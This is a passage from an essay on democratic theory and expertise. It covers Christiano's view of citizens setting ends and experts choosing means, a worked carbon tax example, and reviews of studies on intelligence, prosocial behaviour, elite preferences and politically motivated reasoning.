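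The arrangement fails if the experts quietly pursue aims of their own, as the engineer with a taste for expensive bridges did. Christiano relies on four mechanisms to prevent this. The first is what he calls solidarity. If a party's voters want to cut carbon emissions without making poor households poorer, economists who join the party probably want this too, so they have little reason to mislead members who can't follow the equations. The second is overlapping understanding. An economist can explain a model to a policy analyst, who explains it to a journalist or legislator, who explains it to voters. Each step loses some detail, often the detail needed to choose between rival theories, but the people involved know enough to notice some bad arguments. Third, competition gives the other parties' economists a reason to publicise any mistake. Finally, experts and politicians face sanctions,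 since an economist caught in an error loses standing among colleagues, and a politician who ignores the evidence may lose the support of activists or voters.

At first Christiano thought it was enough that experts actually pursued the citizens' aims, whether or not citizens could tell. The philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that citizens also need some reasonable confidence that experts are doing so, and Christiano (2015) accepts this in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*. He thinks the same four mechanisms can give citizens this confidence, even if they don't understand the science, because the mechanisms set off "alarm bells" when the science behind a party's policy falls seriously below the standards of the experts' own community.

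But the absence of objections from experts is reassuring only if they would have objected to a mistake. The mechanisms should catch mistakes that some experts recognise and have a reason to expose, but they will miss a mistake that all the experts share, perhaps because few of them have ever been poor. Christiano sees this danger, so he wants citizens to influence research as well. Parties and interest groups can bring experts new problems to study, and experiences that existing theories don't explain. He admits, however, that these groups do not adequately represent every part of his own society, and he doesn't say how to change that. If the families on the river bank have no organisation, they probably have no economist to object on their behalf either.

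### A carbon tax

A carbon tax, which charges people for the carbon dioxide they emit, shows how hard it is to separate ends from means. If voters have chosen to cut emissions as cheaply as possible, every remaining question seems to be one of economics.

Imagine a country with equal numbers of two kinds of household. The poorer kind has an income of $20,000 a year and emits 10 tonnes, and the richer kind has an income of $150,000 and emits 25 tonnes. At $50 a tonne, the poorer household pays $500 and the richer one $1,250. The government then has to do something with the money:

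| Use of the revenue | Poorer household | Richer household |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payments to all households | gains $375 | loses $375 |
| Income tax cut in proportion to income | loses $294 | gains $294 |
| Repaying public debt | loses $500 | loses $1,250 |

Emitting a tonne costs the same in all three cases, so emissions should fall by roughly the same amount. An economist might recommend the income tax cut because it encourages people to work, which would make it the cheapest plan for the country as a whole. She would be doing what the voters asked. But acting "as cheaply as possible" means counting every dollar equally, whoever loses it, and voters may not have realised they were agreeing to this.

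The rate of the tax raises a similar problem. To decide whether $50 is too much, economists compare it with the damage that a tonne of carbon dioxide does, much of which lies far in the future. They usually discount future damage by some percentage a year. At 1%, $1,000 of damage in a hundred years counts as about $370 today. At 3% it counts as $52, and at 5% as less than $8. The right percentage depends partly on how rich people will be by then, which economists can try to forecast. It also depends on how much weight to give the interests of people not yet born, and a ministry that uses 3% because everyone else does is deciding that for the voters.

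Christiano can reply that these are trade-offs, which he leaves to citizens. I think this is right in principle, but it makes the citizens' job much bigger. They choose between a few parties, whose manifestos rarely mention a discount rate. They also can't sensibly say how much they would give up for lower emissions until experts tell them what the options cost, and the answer may change their minds about the aim. Christiano describes a process that citizens start and experts complete, but the question of a carbon tax would have to go back and forth between them several times. Dewey's advice to treat policies as working hypotheses, and to revise them as their consequences appear, fits this better.

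Disagreement among experts also gives policymakers room to make value judgments. When several theories have substantial support, Christiano lets policymakers act on any of them, even if they have no good reason to prefer the one they choose. He accepts that this may make the choice of policy largely arbitrary. Suppose one well-supported model predicts that the tax will eliminate 2,000 mining jobs and another predicts 20,000. A government that wants the tax will use the lower figure. It has followed Christiano's rule, but it has also decided how much risk the miners should bear. Experts would leave more of this decision to the public if they published the results of both models under each of the revenue plans, instead of recommending a single best policy.

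### Getting used to a bad shoe

People often adjust their wishes to what they can get, forming what philosophers call adapted preferences. Aesop's fox, for example, decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that people who live in lasting hardship may learn to want very little, so their contentment is poor evidence that they are doing well. If so, letting citizens choose the ends could leave the worst-off with less than they need, because they will ask for too little.

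Christiano gives sexual harassment as an example. For a long time, people didn't think that free-wheeling talk about sex in an office could intimidate the women who worked there. He suggests that the women themselves may not have seen clearly that it silenced them. It took decades to develop the concept of sexual harassment and understand its effects.

A smoker who wants to be healthy but underestimates the risk of cigarettes has made a simpler mistake, which a doctor can correct with facts. A person with an adapted preference may keep it even after learning all the facts, because she has changed her mind about what is worth wanting.

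Others wouldn't necessarily choose better for her. Comfortable people adapt to their circumstances too, and may regard their advantages as normal or even necessary. Open discussion may help. *Democratic Justice, Argumentative Dialogue, And Political Legitimacy (1998)*, which draws on Christiano's earlier work, argues that people have power only when they know which policies will promote their interests, and that everyone is most likely to learn this where everyone can join the discussion. Villagers who have never had a Sunday bus may not ask for one until they hear how the next village uses theirs.

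Letting people try the alternative can sometimes show whether their preference had adapted to limited options. If hardly anyone wants to go back, their earlier contentment probably reflected a lack of choice. The test is imperfect, because people get used to the new arrangement too. Some adaptation is also sensible. A man who goes deaf and discovers a love of painting hasn't fooled himself, and an official who treats every modest wish as a sign of deprivation will overrule people who mean what they say. Adapted preferences are a strong reason to widen people's choices before asking what they want, though they give only weak support for not asking at all.

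### Can anyone be an expert on ends?

Christiano objects to giving anyone official status as an expert on what a society should aim for. Citizens disagree deeply about values, so there is no public standard for picking out moral experts, and any official list would openly favour the interests of some people over others. His argument is about power, and he doesn't deny that some people know more than others about these aims. He thinks individuals may be able to recognise such people and choose to listen to them.

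The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that some people are experts on moral questions. Moral philosophers know the concepts, have practice in spotting bad arguments, and can spend their working lives on questions that other people have less time for. It would be surprising if none of this helped. Some people are also clearly worse than average at moral judgement, so presumably others are better. Even Jefferson thought that some people have a stronger moral sense than others, though he didn't think they acquired it by studying.

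The main argument against moral expertise is that the supposed experts disagree about the most basic questions. A utilitarian judges an action by how much well-being it produces, while a follower of Kant thinks some actions are wrong however much good they do. If they reach opposite verdicts on the same case, at least one of them is wrong despite years of training. Engineers disagree too, but they can eventually see whether a bridge stands, and there is no comparable test for a moral theory. Experimenters have also found that even trained philosophers can be swayed by irrelevant factors, such as the order in which they read the cases.

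These objections don't rule out a more modest kind of expertise. Anyone can check whether a moral argument contradicts itself, relies on a false claim or leaves out somebody who will be harmed. A person could become an expert at finding such faults and still have no special knowledge of how much equality a country should give up for security.

Philosophers also disagree about whether to defer to moral experts. David Enoch defends deference on the grounds that it reduces the risk of wronging other people. If I judge a kind of case correctly 60% of the time and a friend does so 80% of the time, deferring to her would halve the number of people I wrong. If I insisted on my own judgement, I would wrong more people for the sake of my independence. Alison Hills replies that someone who merely defers may do the right thing without understanding why it is right, so he can't explain it to others or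 apply the same reasons to the next case.

On public policy, Enoch's argument seems stronger, because a miner who unfairly loses his job gets no comfort from knowing that voters thought for themselves. But the argument works only if I can tell that my friend is more reliable than I am. Christiano doubts that a layperson is justified in choosing between two camps of scientists unless nearly all the experts are on one side, and moral philosophers seldom agree that much. And if all voters defer to the same moral adviser, they lose the benefit of many independent judgments, as they do when they copy an opinion leader.

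Voters can use a critic's help without deferring to her moral judgement. Suppose a philosopher notices that the ministry's estimate of climate damage leaves out everyone who lives abroad. A voter can then look at the estimate and decide for himself whether a foreign farmer's flooded field should count.

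## Do more intelligent people favour policies that serve everyone?

A voter who knows all about climate damage can still misjudge a carbon tax if he doesn't foresee how other people will respond to it. Similarly, a rush-hour toll on a town's bridge makes crossing more expensive, so a resident who assumes traffic will stay the same will see only a loss. But if enough drivers leave earlier or take the bus, everybody may get to work sooner. Economists call the higher price a direct effect. They call the lighter traffic an equilibrium effect because it appears only after people have adjusted to the toll and to one another.

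*Cognitive Abilities and the Demand for Bad Policy* (Nunnari, Proto and Rustichini, 2025) tests whether more intelligent people are better at seeing equilibrium effects and choose policies accordingly.

### A tax worth having

They recruited 701 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. On the first day, participants took a cognitive reflection test and tried 18 Raven's matrices, puzzles that ask for the missing piece of an abstract pattern. On the second day, they played a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. It had an untaxed and a taxed version, with these payoffs in points:

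| What the players do | Untaxed game | Taxed game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 each | 8 each |
| Both defect | 5 each | 1 each |
| You cooperate, the other defects | 3 for you | 2 for you |
| You defect, the other cooperates | 11 for you | 7 for you |

The untaxed game is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns you two more points whatever the other player does, so two players who notice this get 5 each when they could have had 9 each by cooperating. The tax takes 1 point from anyone who cooperates and 4 from anyone who defects, and nobody receives the revenue. Every payoff is lower, but cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other player does, so two players who notice this get 8 each instead of 5.

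Participants played the untaxed game five times and saw the result each time. They played the taxed game once without seeing the result, so it was more like an untried reform. Then they chose twice which version to play. Before each choice, they learned how many of the 18 matrices their opponent had solved. One opponent had solved 3 and the other 15, and the average was 9. Everyone faced both opponents, in random order, so the researchers could see how the same person's choice changed with the opponent's score.

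The taxed game was unpopular, but participants with higher matrix scores were more likely to choose it when their opponent had a high score. The likelihood rose by about 6 percentage points for each standard deviation in their own score (15 points on an IQ scale). When the opponent had a low score, their own score made no significant difference. The reflection test added little by itself, but with a high-scoring opponent, people at or above the median on both tests were 9 percentage points more likely to choose the taxed game than people below it on both. Graduates also responded more to a high-scoring opponent than people with only a secondary education did, even after the researchers accounted for test scores.

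These effects are modest. By the first estimate, a person with an IQ of 130 would be only about 12 percentage points more likely than an average person to choose the better rule. The relationship also wasn't linear, since the lowest scorers chose the taxed game more often than people in the middle. Nunnari and colleagues estimate that people tended to adapt their choice profitably to their opponent only if their IQ was above about 115, which is true of roughly one person in six.

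### Able people who doubt their neighbours

The most important result for politics is that able people may reject a good reform because they doubt that others will understand it. Suppose you expect your opponent to choose the better action with probability p, whichever game you play. You would cooperate in the taxed game and expect 2 + 6p points, or defect in the untaxed game and expect 11 − 6p, so you gain from the tax only if p is above 0.75. In the same way, residents who all understand the bridge toll may vote it down because each wrongly expects the others to pay it and keep driving at eight o'clock.

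A second experiment asked 974 people in the UK about a carbon tax whose revenue would go back to all households in equal payments. Participants imagined either that most citizens could solve at least five out of six matrix puzzles, or that most could solve no more than one. The 739 who owned or leased a car expected other people to cut their driving more in the first case, by a third of a standard deviation. Their own support for the tax rose by only a tenth of a standard deviation. Support rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when participants imagined that eight citizens in ten, rather than two, thought the tax would make them drive less.

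In this survey, people with higher matrix scores were no more likely than others to support the carbon tax, and they were less willing to cut their own driving. People with postgraduate degrees were more supportive of the tax. Being able to work out the consequences of an abstract game therefore does not necessarily lead people to support a real policy with a similar structure, perhaps because their cars, incomes and opinions about the government also affect their views.

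Participants who doubted low-scoring opponents were right to avoid the tax if they only wanted points. Against such opponents, a player who chose the untaxed game and defected would have earned 8.4 points on average, compared with 7.2 for choosing the tax and cooperating. The untaxed game paid more mainly because 57% of low scorers still cooperated there, so a defector could take advantage of them. Low scorers' misunderstanding of the tax mattered less, since about 87% of them cooperated in the taxed game, and it would have paid only 8 points even if all of them had.

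Nobody lost anything by this in the experiment, because the opponents had already played against other people and kept what they earned then. The researchers arranged it this way so that generosity couldn't affect the results. In a real town, the opponents would be neighbours, and the choice would affect them too. If the same payoffs had applied to both players, the able player would have gained 1.2 points by keeping the untaxed game, and the low scorer would have lost 4. The experiment shows that intelligence helps people find the rule that is best for themselves. That rule is also best for everyone when the others are equally quick to defect, but not when some of them are easy to exploit.

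Nunnari and colleagues also asked their first group what would follow from a higher minimum wage and from lower immigration. They counted the indirect effects in each answer, such as firms closing or prices rising, but didn't check whether those effects would really happen. People with higher reflection scores listed more of them, while matrix scores made no difference. Participants' politics mattered about as much as reflection did. Right-leaning people thought of more indirect effects of a higher minimum wage, and left-leaning people thought of more for lower immigration.

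### Giving, voting and eco-friendly cars

The game excluded generosity, so it can't show whether intelligent people care about others. The largest study of that question is *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, by the Swedish economists Elinder and Erixson (2025). Almost all Swedish men of the generation they studied took an intelligence test at 18 or 19, when they enlisted for military service. The study linked the scores of 1.2 million people to official records of what they did decades later.

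Uppsala University's *Intelligence linked to behaviors that benefit society* examines three kinds of behaviour that involve some personal sacrifice and mostly benefit others. The first was giving at least 200 kronor (about $20) to an approved charity between 2012 and 2015. The second was voting in the 2009 European Parliament election, in which fewer than half of Swedes took part. The third was living in a household with a car that could run on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity. People who were one standard deviation higher in intelligence were 40% more likely to give, 31% more likely to vote and 14% more likely to have such a car.

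These are relative increases. In an earlier version, Elinder and Erixson report increases of about 7 percentage points for giving, 13 for voting and 2 for cars. Men with the top score were five times as likely to give as men with the lowest and three times as likely to vote. The roughly 3,000 women who had enlisted voluntarily showed a similar pattern for giving and voting, though not clearly for cars.

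Intelligent men may have grown up in families that taught them to give and vote. To account for this, Elinder and Erixson compared nearly 6,000 pairs of male twins, who usually share parents, a neighbourhood and a school. The twin with the higher score was still more likely to give, so family did not explain everything, but the difference fell from 7.6 percentage points per standard deviation to 4.7. For voting, it fell from 12.9 points to 4.8. The association with cars remained positive but, according to *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* (Petrova, 2026), it was not statistically significant in the published version.

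Family background therefore explains a good part of the association. *Learning to give* (2026) similarly finds that genes and shared family influences both contribute to the link between education and prosocial behaviour. The twin comparison can't rule out every other explanation, since most twins are not genetically identical and even identical twins have different friends and illnesses. Income does not seem to explain the association, which hardly changed when the economists accounted for it.

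All this is better evidence of good will than of good judgement. A record of who voted doesn't show whom they voted for, or whether they had thought about it. A person can give generously to a charity that achieves nothing. Buying an ethanol car comes closest to a judgement about means, but it is hard to assess whether that judgement is good. Such a car can usually run on petrol too, and whether ethanol helps the climate depends on how people grow and process the crop, so someone may buy one with the best intentions and emit nearly as much as before.

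Cleon's complaint was about clever people's aims, so their good will still matters to the old dispute. The cleverest Swedes gave and voted the most, which would be surprising if intelligence usually made people more self-seeking. In a separate survey of 581 men who had taken the enlistment test, higher scorers also described themselves as more altruistic, by 0.15 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intelligence. But people who give to charity don't necessarily support policies that serve everyone. A donor to famine relief may still want a tax system that suits his own income, and the Swedish records don't measure support for such policies.

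Laboratory experiments on giving are less consistent than the Swedish records. Elinder and Erixson list several in which more intelligent people gave away less money, several in which they gave more, and a few that found no difference. Students dividing small sums for an hour may not behave as they would with their own salaries, but these mixed results are a reason not to generalise from three behaviours in Sweden.

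### Yale law students and the price of giving

*The Distributional Preferences of an Elite* (2015), by the economist Raymond Fisman and three colleagues, gives a much less flattering picture of able people. It compared 208 students at Yale Law School, whose graduates often go on to powerful positions, with 309 Americans aged 40 or under who broadly represented the population.

Participants divided money between themselves and an anonymous person, and the price of giving changed from round to round. Suppose you have $10 and want both of you to end up with the same amount. If every dollar you give up becomes 50 cents for the other person, you have to give up $6.67, which leaves you both with $3.33. If every dollar becomes $2 instead, you need to give up only $3.33, which leaves you both with $6.67. Someone who cares about equality therefore gives up more when giving is expensive, while someone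 who cares about efficiency, meaning the total amount the two people receive, gives up more when it is cheap.

The Practice's *Economic Inequality* (2015) reports that almost 80% of the Yale students were focused on efficiency, compared with just under half of the general sample. *The Distributional Preferences of Americans* (Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv, 2014), an earlier study of ordinary Americans, had also found roughly equal numbers focused on efficiency and on equality. The game measured selfishness separately, by how much weight a player gave the other person's payoff. Fewer of the Yale students than of other Americans were fair-minded, giving it as much weight as their own, and more were selfish, giving it none.

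Selfishness tends to lower an official's congruence, but preferring efficiency to equality does not obviously do so. A person who would give up $10 of her own so that a stranger gets $20 cares about efficiency and is the opposite of selfish. She has taken a position on the kind of trade-off that Dahl thought nobody could settle scientifically. But if the people who write policy take one position and half the public takes the other, that half's view may lose without anyone noticing. For example, an official with the typical Yale student's preferences might well spend the revenue from a carbon tax on cutting income tax instead of on equal payments.

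Elections would not necessarily correct this. The students identified as Democrats rather than Republicans by more than ten to one, though Democrats are usually the more egalitarian party. Christiano hoped that experts who join a party would share its voters' aims, but these students show that people can support the same party while weighing equality quite differently. Their choices in the game also reflected their behaviour outside the laboratory, since students who cared more about equality were more likely to take jobs in nonprofit organisations (Bownds, 2015, *The wealthy are different from you and me*).

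The study did not measure the students' intelligence. Yale selects applicants partly for high test scores, but it also gets people who are ambitious, well connected and often rich. One of the researchers, the law professor Daniel Markovits, called the result "an eliteness effect" in the student newspaper Yale Daily News' *Are the elite fundamentally different from other Americans*. The study also included Berkeley undergraduates and people with high incomes and postgraduate degrees. Both groups were more selfish than the Yale students and less focused on efficiency. If selfishness simply rose with test scores, the Yale students would probably have been the most selfish.

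Teaching also explains part of the difference. Yale Law School assigns students to their first-term teachers at random, creating a natural experiment. *Exposure to Ideology and Distributional Preferences* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2009) found that students whose teachers stressed traditional economic ideas put more weight on efficiency than students whose teachers drew on the humanities. All the students had been admitted to Yale and were assigned at random, so the difference can't come from intelligence.

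In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025), Marcel Preuss and colleagues asked Ivy League business students to divide earnings between two other people, so the students' own money was not at stake. The students accepted much more inequality than Americans in general, whether it came from luck or merit, and they redistributed far less when redistribution reduced the total. This supports the earlier finding about efficiency in a different kind of elite. But the students had chosen a business education, so this study can't separate ability from interests and training either.

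### Do clever people have weaker moral convictions?

In *Higher Cognitive Ability Linked to Weaker Moral Foundations in UK Adults* (2025), Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates measured people's cognitive ability and used a questionnaire to measure how far they agreed with statements about caring for others, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority and purity. More able people tended to endorse these values less strongly. This was true of caring and fairness as well as loyalty and authority, so the finding does not just reflect clever people being less traditional.

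This need not contradict the Swedish results, because Zakharin and Bates asked what people agreed with, whereas Elinder and Erixson found out what they did. Somebody who thinks of exceptions will hesitate to agree strongly with a general statement such as "everyone should get the same", but may still give money to strangers. Weaker agreement could also mean that able people find it easier to argue themselves out of an obligation, as Jefferson feared of his professor. A questionnaire can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers would have to follow the same people and see whether those who qualify their principles also keep them less often.

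### Thinking like an economist

Researchers can more easily study whether intelligent people know more about what policies do, at least if economists are right about the economy. In *Intelligence Makes People Think Like Economists* (2010), Bryan Caplan and Stephen Miller used a large American survey that included a ten-word vocabulary test, a rough measure of intelligence. Caplan had earlier found that education best predicted whether a member of the public agreed with economists. Once he and Miller accounted for vocabulary scores, education mattered much less, and intelligence became the best predictor. Education still mattered more than intelligence on some subjects, especially international trade.

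This might mean that clever people work out for themselves what economists have discovered. They might also read more newspapers, or mix with people who studied economics. When economists say that free trade is good for a country, they often mean that the winners gain more than the losers lose. Anyone who agrees has accepted a claim about the effects of trade, and may also have accepted that a policy should be judged by its total effect. The results from the Yale students suggest that educated people are more willing than others to judge policies this way, and that economics teaching encourages it. Agreement with economists can therefore reflect people's values as well as their understanding of what policies do.

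Agreeing with economists is also different from being economically conservative (favouring lower taxes, less regulation and less redistribution). A meta-analysis by Alexander Jedinger and Axel Burger (2022), *Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes?*, found a correlation of only 0.07 between cognitive ability and economic conservatism. This would mean that about 52% of people of above-average ability are more economically conservative than average, compared with 48% of the rest. In Nunnari and colleagues' British sample, people with higher matrix scores placed themselves slightly further to the left in general. Intelligence is therefore a poor predictor of a voter's economic politics, and a council of clever people would probably disagree about taxes as much as any other council.

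### Errors that don't cancel out

Caplan's larger claim, in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), is that voters make systematic errors about the economy, which don't cancel out in a large electorate as random guesses do. Caplan compared the answers of 1,510 members of the American public with those of 250 economists in a survey from 1996, and identified four biases:

- People underestimate the benefits of markets.
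- They underestimate the benefits of dealing with foreigners.
- They judge prosperity by the number of jobs, when what matters more is how much people produce.
- They are too pessimistic about how the economy is doing.

Economists may see the economy differently because they are richer than most people and have safer jobs. Caplan therefore estimated what the public would believe if people had a doctorate in economics but kept their own incomes, job security and politics. Most of the gap between economists and the public remained after he accounted for these differences, and he concluded that the public was mistaken.

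His conclusion depends on the economists being right. That is a reasonable assumption on many questions, but they could share an error. In 1996 most of them thought that trade with poor countries did little harm to American workers. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson later found that competition from China had eliminated many manufacturing jobs in some regions, which were slow to recover. A factory worker who said in 1996 that trade would hurt people like him was right about his own town, while the economists were considering a slightly different question, the effect on the whole country.

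### What would an informed public want?

Caplan's calculation estimates what political scientists call enlightened preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more. Scott Althaus used the method in the 1990s to study American opinion on many issues, and Brennan's simulated oracle is based on it. Researchers survey people about their opinions and circumstances and ask them some factual questions. They then work out how opinion differs between well-informed and poorly informed people who are otherwise similar, and predict what everyone would say if they all had the highest level of knowledge.

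Imagine a survey of the town's 600 tenants and 400 homeowners about the bridge toll:

| Group | Well informed | In favour | Poorly informed | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 100 | 70% | 500 | 50% |
| Homeowners | 200 | 40% | 200 | 30% |

Of all residents, 46% favour the toll. Among well-informed residents, 50% do, but homeowners make up two thirds of that group and only two fifths of the town. The method corrects for this by assuming that all 600 tenants would support the toll at the same rate as the well-informed tenants, and all 400 homeowners at the same rate as the well-informed homeowners. This raises support to 58%. A vote would defeat the toll, although the method predicts that an informed town would pass it.

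Althaus found differences of this kind on many real questions. His simulated public was more liberal than the actual one on some social issues, such as abortion, and more in favour of limited government. These differences count against the view that ignorance cancels out. They don't show that the clever should rule, because the method takes every group's values into account and changes only what people know.

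It is hard to be sure that knowledge causes the difference. Suppose that 80% of tenants who drive across the bridge to work favour the toll, since it would clear the road for them, and that 40% of other tenants favour it. In both groups, knowledge makes no difference to support. Suppose also that drivers follow the news about the bridge, so that they make up three quarters of the well-informed tenants but only a quarter of the rest. Support will then be 70% among well-informed tenants and 50% among the others, as in the table, but teaching every tenant the facts would change nobody's mind. A statistician who knows who drives to work can correct for this, but the simulated oracle still can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of unrecorded differences in social position that go with it.

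An experiment can separate the effect of knowledge from that of social position, because the researcher decides at random who learns the facts. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), Martin Gilens told some Americans that crime had been falling, and they were less likely than those not told to want more spending on prisons. He told some that foreign aid takes less than 1% of federal spending, and they were less likely to want it cut. Social position can't explain these differences, so some people held opinions that they would have changed had they known a single fact.

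Gilens's results are narrower than Althaus's because they concern one fact at a time and the researcher chose each fact. Someone who wanted more prisons could have told people about a crime that had become more common. The new facts also had the most influence on people who already knew a lot about politics. These people still had something to learn, since knowing about politics in general doesn't mean knowing the crime rate, and Gilens thought they were better at working out what a new fact meant for a policy they had an opinion about.

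## Does reflection correct political bias or defend it?

The skill Gilens saw in well-informed people could also help them dismiss facts they dislike. A resident who hates the bridge toll and is good with figures can search a report that supports the toll until she finds a weakness, then accept a report against it without checking.

Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning towards a conclusion one wants rather than towards accuracy. They disagree about how reflection affects it. One hypothesis is that political bias comes from quick, careless thinking, so people who check their first answer should end up closer to the truth, and therefore to one another. The rival hypothesis is that people use their reasoning skill to defend what their side believes, so able reasoners from opposing parties should end up further apart than less able ones.

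Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, favour the second hypothesis and give a reason to expect it. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate or on policy, so a mistake does him no harm. Disagreeing with his friends and colleagues may lose him their trust. He therefore benefits from believing what they believe, and a clever person benefits just as much. If everybody does this, the country can't agree on the facts, and everybody is worse off.

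Kahan and colleagues think this happens only when a belief has come to signal membership in a group, which is rare. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. Residents would presumably read a report on the bridge's piers without much bias, unless the parties had taken opposing positions on them.

### The same table, twice

In 2013 the researchers gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each participant then saw one table of results. Some read that it came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that it compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. The numbers were the same:

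| | Rash got better, or crime fell | Rash got worse, or crime rose | Share with the good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream, or had the ban | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

People who used the cream were less likely to recover. Of the 298 users, 74.8% got better, compared with 83.6% of the 128 non-users. Participants did not see the last column. Without it, the cream seems to work, because 223 users got better while only 75 got worse, and only 107 non-users got better. But far more people used the cream than went without it, so one has to compare shares.

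Other participants saw the same numbers with the two column headings swapped, so that the data favoured the cream or the ban. The tempting answer was wrong in every version, and 59% of participants gave it. Because of the swap, the tempting answer agreed with a participant's politics in one handgun version and conflicted with them in the other.

Politics made no difference to answers about the skin cream, and about 75% of the most numerate tenth answered correctly. Only 57% of that group answered correctly about the handgun ban. Liberal Democrats did better when the data showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans did better when the data showed that it increased crime. Partisans were more likely to be right when the correct answer suited them, by 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy scores and by 45 points among people with high scores.

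Kahan and colleagues infer that numerate people did the division only when they disliked the tempting answer, and otherwise accepted it, as most other people did.

This result doesn't show that numerate people judged worse. When the correct answer suited their side, numerate conservatives were 21 percentage points more likely to find it than less numerate conservatives, and the difference among liberals was 32 points. When it didn't suit them, the differences were 3 and 11 points, which could easily be chance. So numeracy helped in the first case and did no measurable harm in the second. A town that wanted to know what the table showed would still do best to ask its most numerate residents, including some from each party.

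Evidence from opinion surveys is more worrying. *Pro‐Science Beliefs* (2025) describes research in which more reflective conservatives were less likely than other conservatives to agree with the scientific consensus on climate change, while more reflective liberals were more likely to see climate change as a risk. But the surveys don't show that reflection caused these differences. Reflective conservatives may simply have read more of what conservatives write about the climate.

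### Do able people really show more bias?

Kahan (2013) had already reported that people who scored highest on the cognitive reflection test showed the most ideologically motivated reasoning. Most of the other researchers who have since repeated the experiment with the table have not found that ability increases the bias.

In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) replaced the question about handguns with one about whether a stricter entry policy made immigrants more or less likely to become radicalised. Their 746 participants, mostly British, first spent ten minutes researching the subject online. Participants again read the table in a way that suited their politics, but the more numerate ones were neither more nor less divided than the rest. The researchers had planned for 1,600 participants but could not afford them,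 so they may have missed a small effect. Their numeracy test was also easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, so it could hardly separate very numerate people from fairly numerate ones.

Persson and colleagues followed in 2021 with a preregistered replication, meaning they committed to a method and analysis before collecting the data. Some researchers describe the outcome as a failure to replicate, and others as mixed.

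Kahan and Peters had suggested that such failures might come from small, unrepresentative samples. To address this, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested 2,355 people from a panel chosen to represent the American population. They first confirmed with one of the original researchers that the panel was representative enough. They used the original numbers and five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation.

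Participants were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result suited their politics. More numerate people were more often right, and numeracy helped just as much when the result was unwelcome. On gun control, the original study's topic, the original pattern was if anything reversed. The gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome results was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half, though this contrast could also be due to chance. Stagnaro and colleagues list one earlier successful replication by an independent team, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results.

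I think the large American study should carry the most weight, because it is twice the size of the original and meets the original researchers' objection. The original study's estimate of how much numeracy widened the gap was also very uncertain. It was 20 points, but the data were compatible with anything from 4 to 36.

The evidence is stronger for the bias itself than for the claim that able people have more of it, although the bias does not appear on every topic. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022) gave 1,114 people the same kind of problem about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Researchers have also given such problems to policy professionals, whose job is to read tables like these.

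*Mind over bias* (2025) collected 4,963 ratings of news messages from 504 people in the UK. People favoured the messages that suited them on non-political topics as well as political ones, so party loyalty can't be the only motive for biased reasoning. The study also examined cognitive reflection and inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response. It describes the relationship between such abilities and political bias as contested.

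Making the arithmetic easier may reduce political bias more than finding people who are better at arithmetic. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave participants a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns increased support for extremism, then showed it again with help. Explaining how to do the calculation only slightly reduced the bias towards answers that suited participants' politics, but adding the percentages reduced it substantially. Many people apparently rely on their politics when working out the answer takes effort, but accept an unwelcome answer once they can see it. If so, whoever publishes the figures on the bridge toll can prevent some of the bias by including percentages.

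Reflective people may also be better at asking for the figures they need. In *Patterns between evidence seeking behaviors, reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (2026), participants with higher reflection scores were more likely to request complete statistics and less likely to settle for one or two numbers. Their political ideology made no significant difference. This favours the more hopeful hypothesis, though people who ask for evidence may still not accept it.

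### Bias or a different starting point?

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*. People on opposite sides may judge the same evidence differently because their prior beliefs differ, even if they all want only the truth.

Imagine that a handgun ban must either cut crime or raise it, and that studies of such bans are right four times out of five. A new study finds that the ban raises crime. Four readers apply the laws of probability correctly to what they already believe:

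| Reader | Chance, before reading, that the ban cuts crime | Chance, after reading, that the study is right |
|---|---|---|
| Strong supporter of the ban | 90% | 31% |
| Mild supporter | 60% | 73% |
| Mild opponent | 40% | 86% |
| Strong opponent | 10% | 97% |

The strong supporter thinks the study is probably wrong, and the strong opponent is almost sure it is right. They differ by 66 points, while the two mild readers differ by 13. Neither strong reader has made a mistake or reasoned to protect a political identity. If able people read more about politics and therefore hold firmer opinions, they will disagree more about new evidence than less able people do, without being any more biased.

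Participants in the original experiment had to say what the table showed, not whether they believed it, so the correct answer should not have depended on their prior beliefs. But those beliefs can still affect who checks their answer. Anyone who adds up a restaurant bill and gets £280 instead of £28 will add it up again, because the result is surprising. Expectations seem to have influenced the answers in Kahan and colleagues' data. Whatever their politics, people were about 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the data showed that the ban raised crime. The researchers had not predicted this, and they suggest that many participants on both sides expected the ban not to work.

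Stagnaro and colleagues tested the objection by adjusting for participants' prior beliefs about each topic. People were 6 points more likely to be right when the correct answer matched those beliefs. But they were still 8 points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics, compared with 9 before the adjustment. Prior beliefs therefore explained only a little of the political bias in that study.

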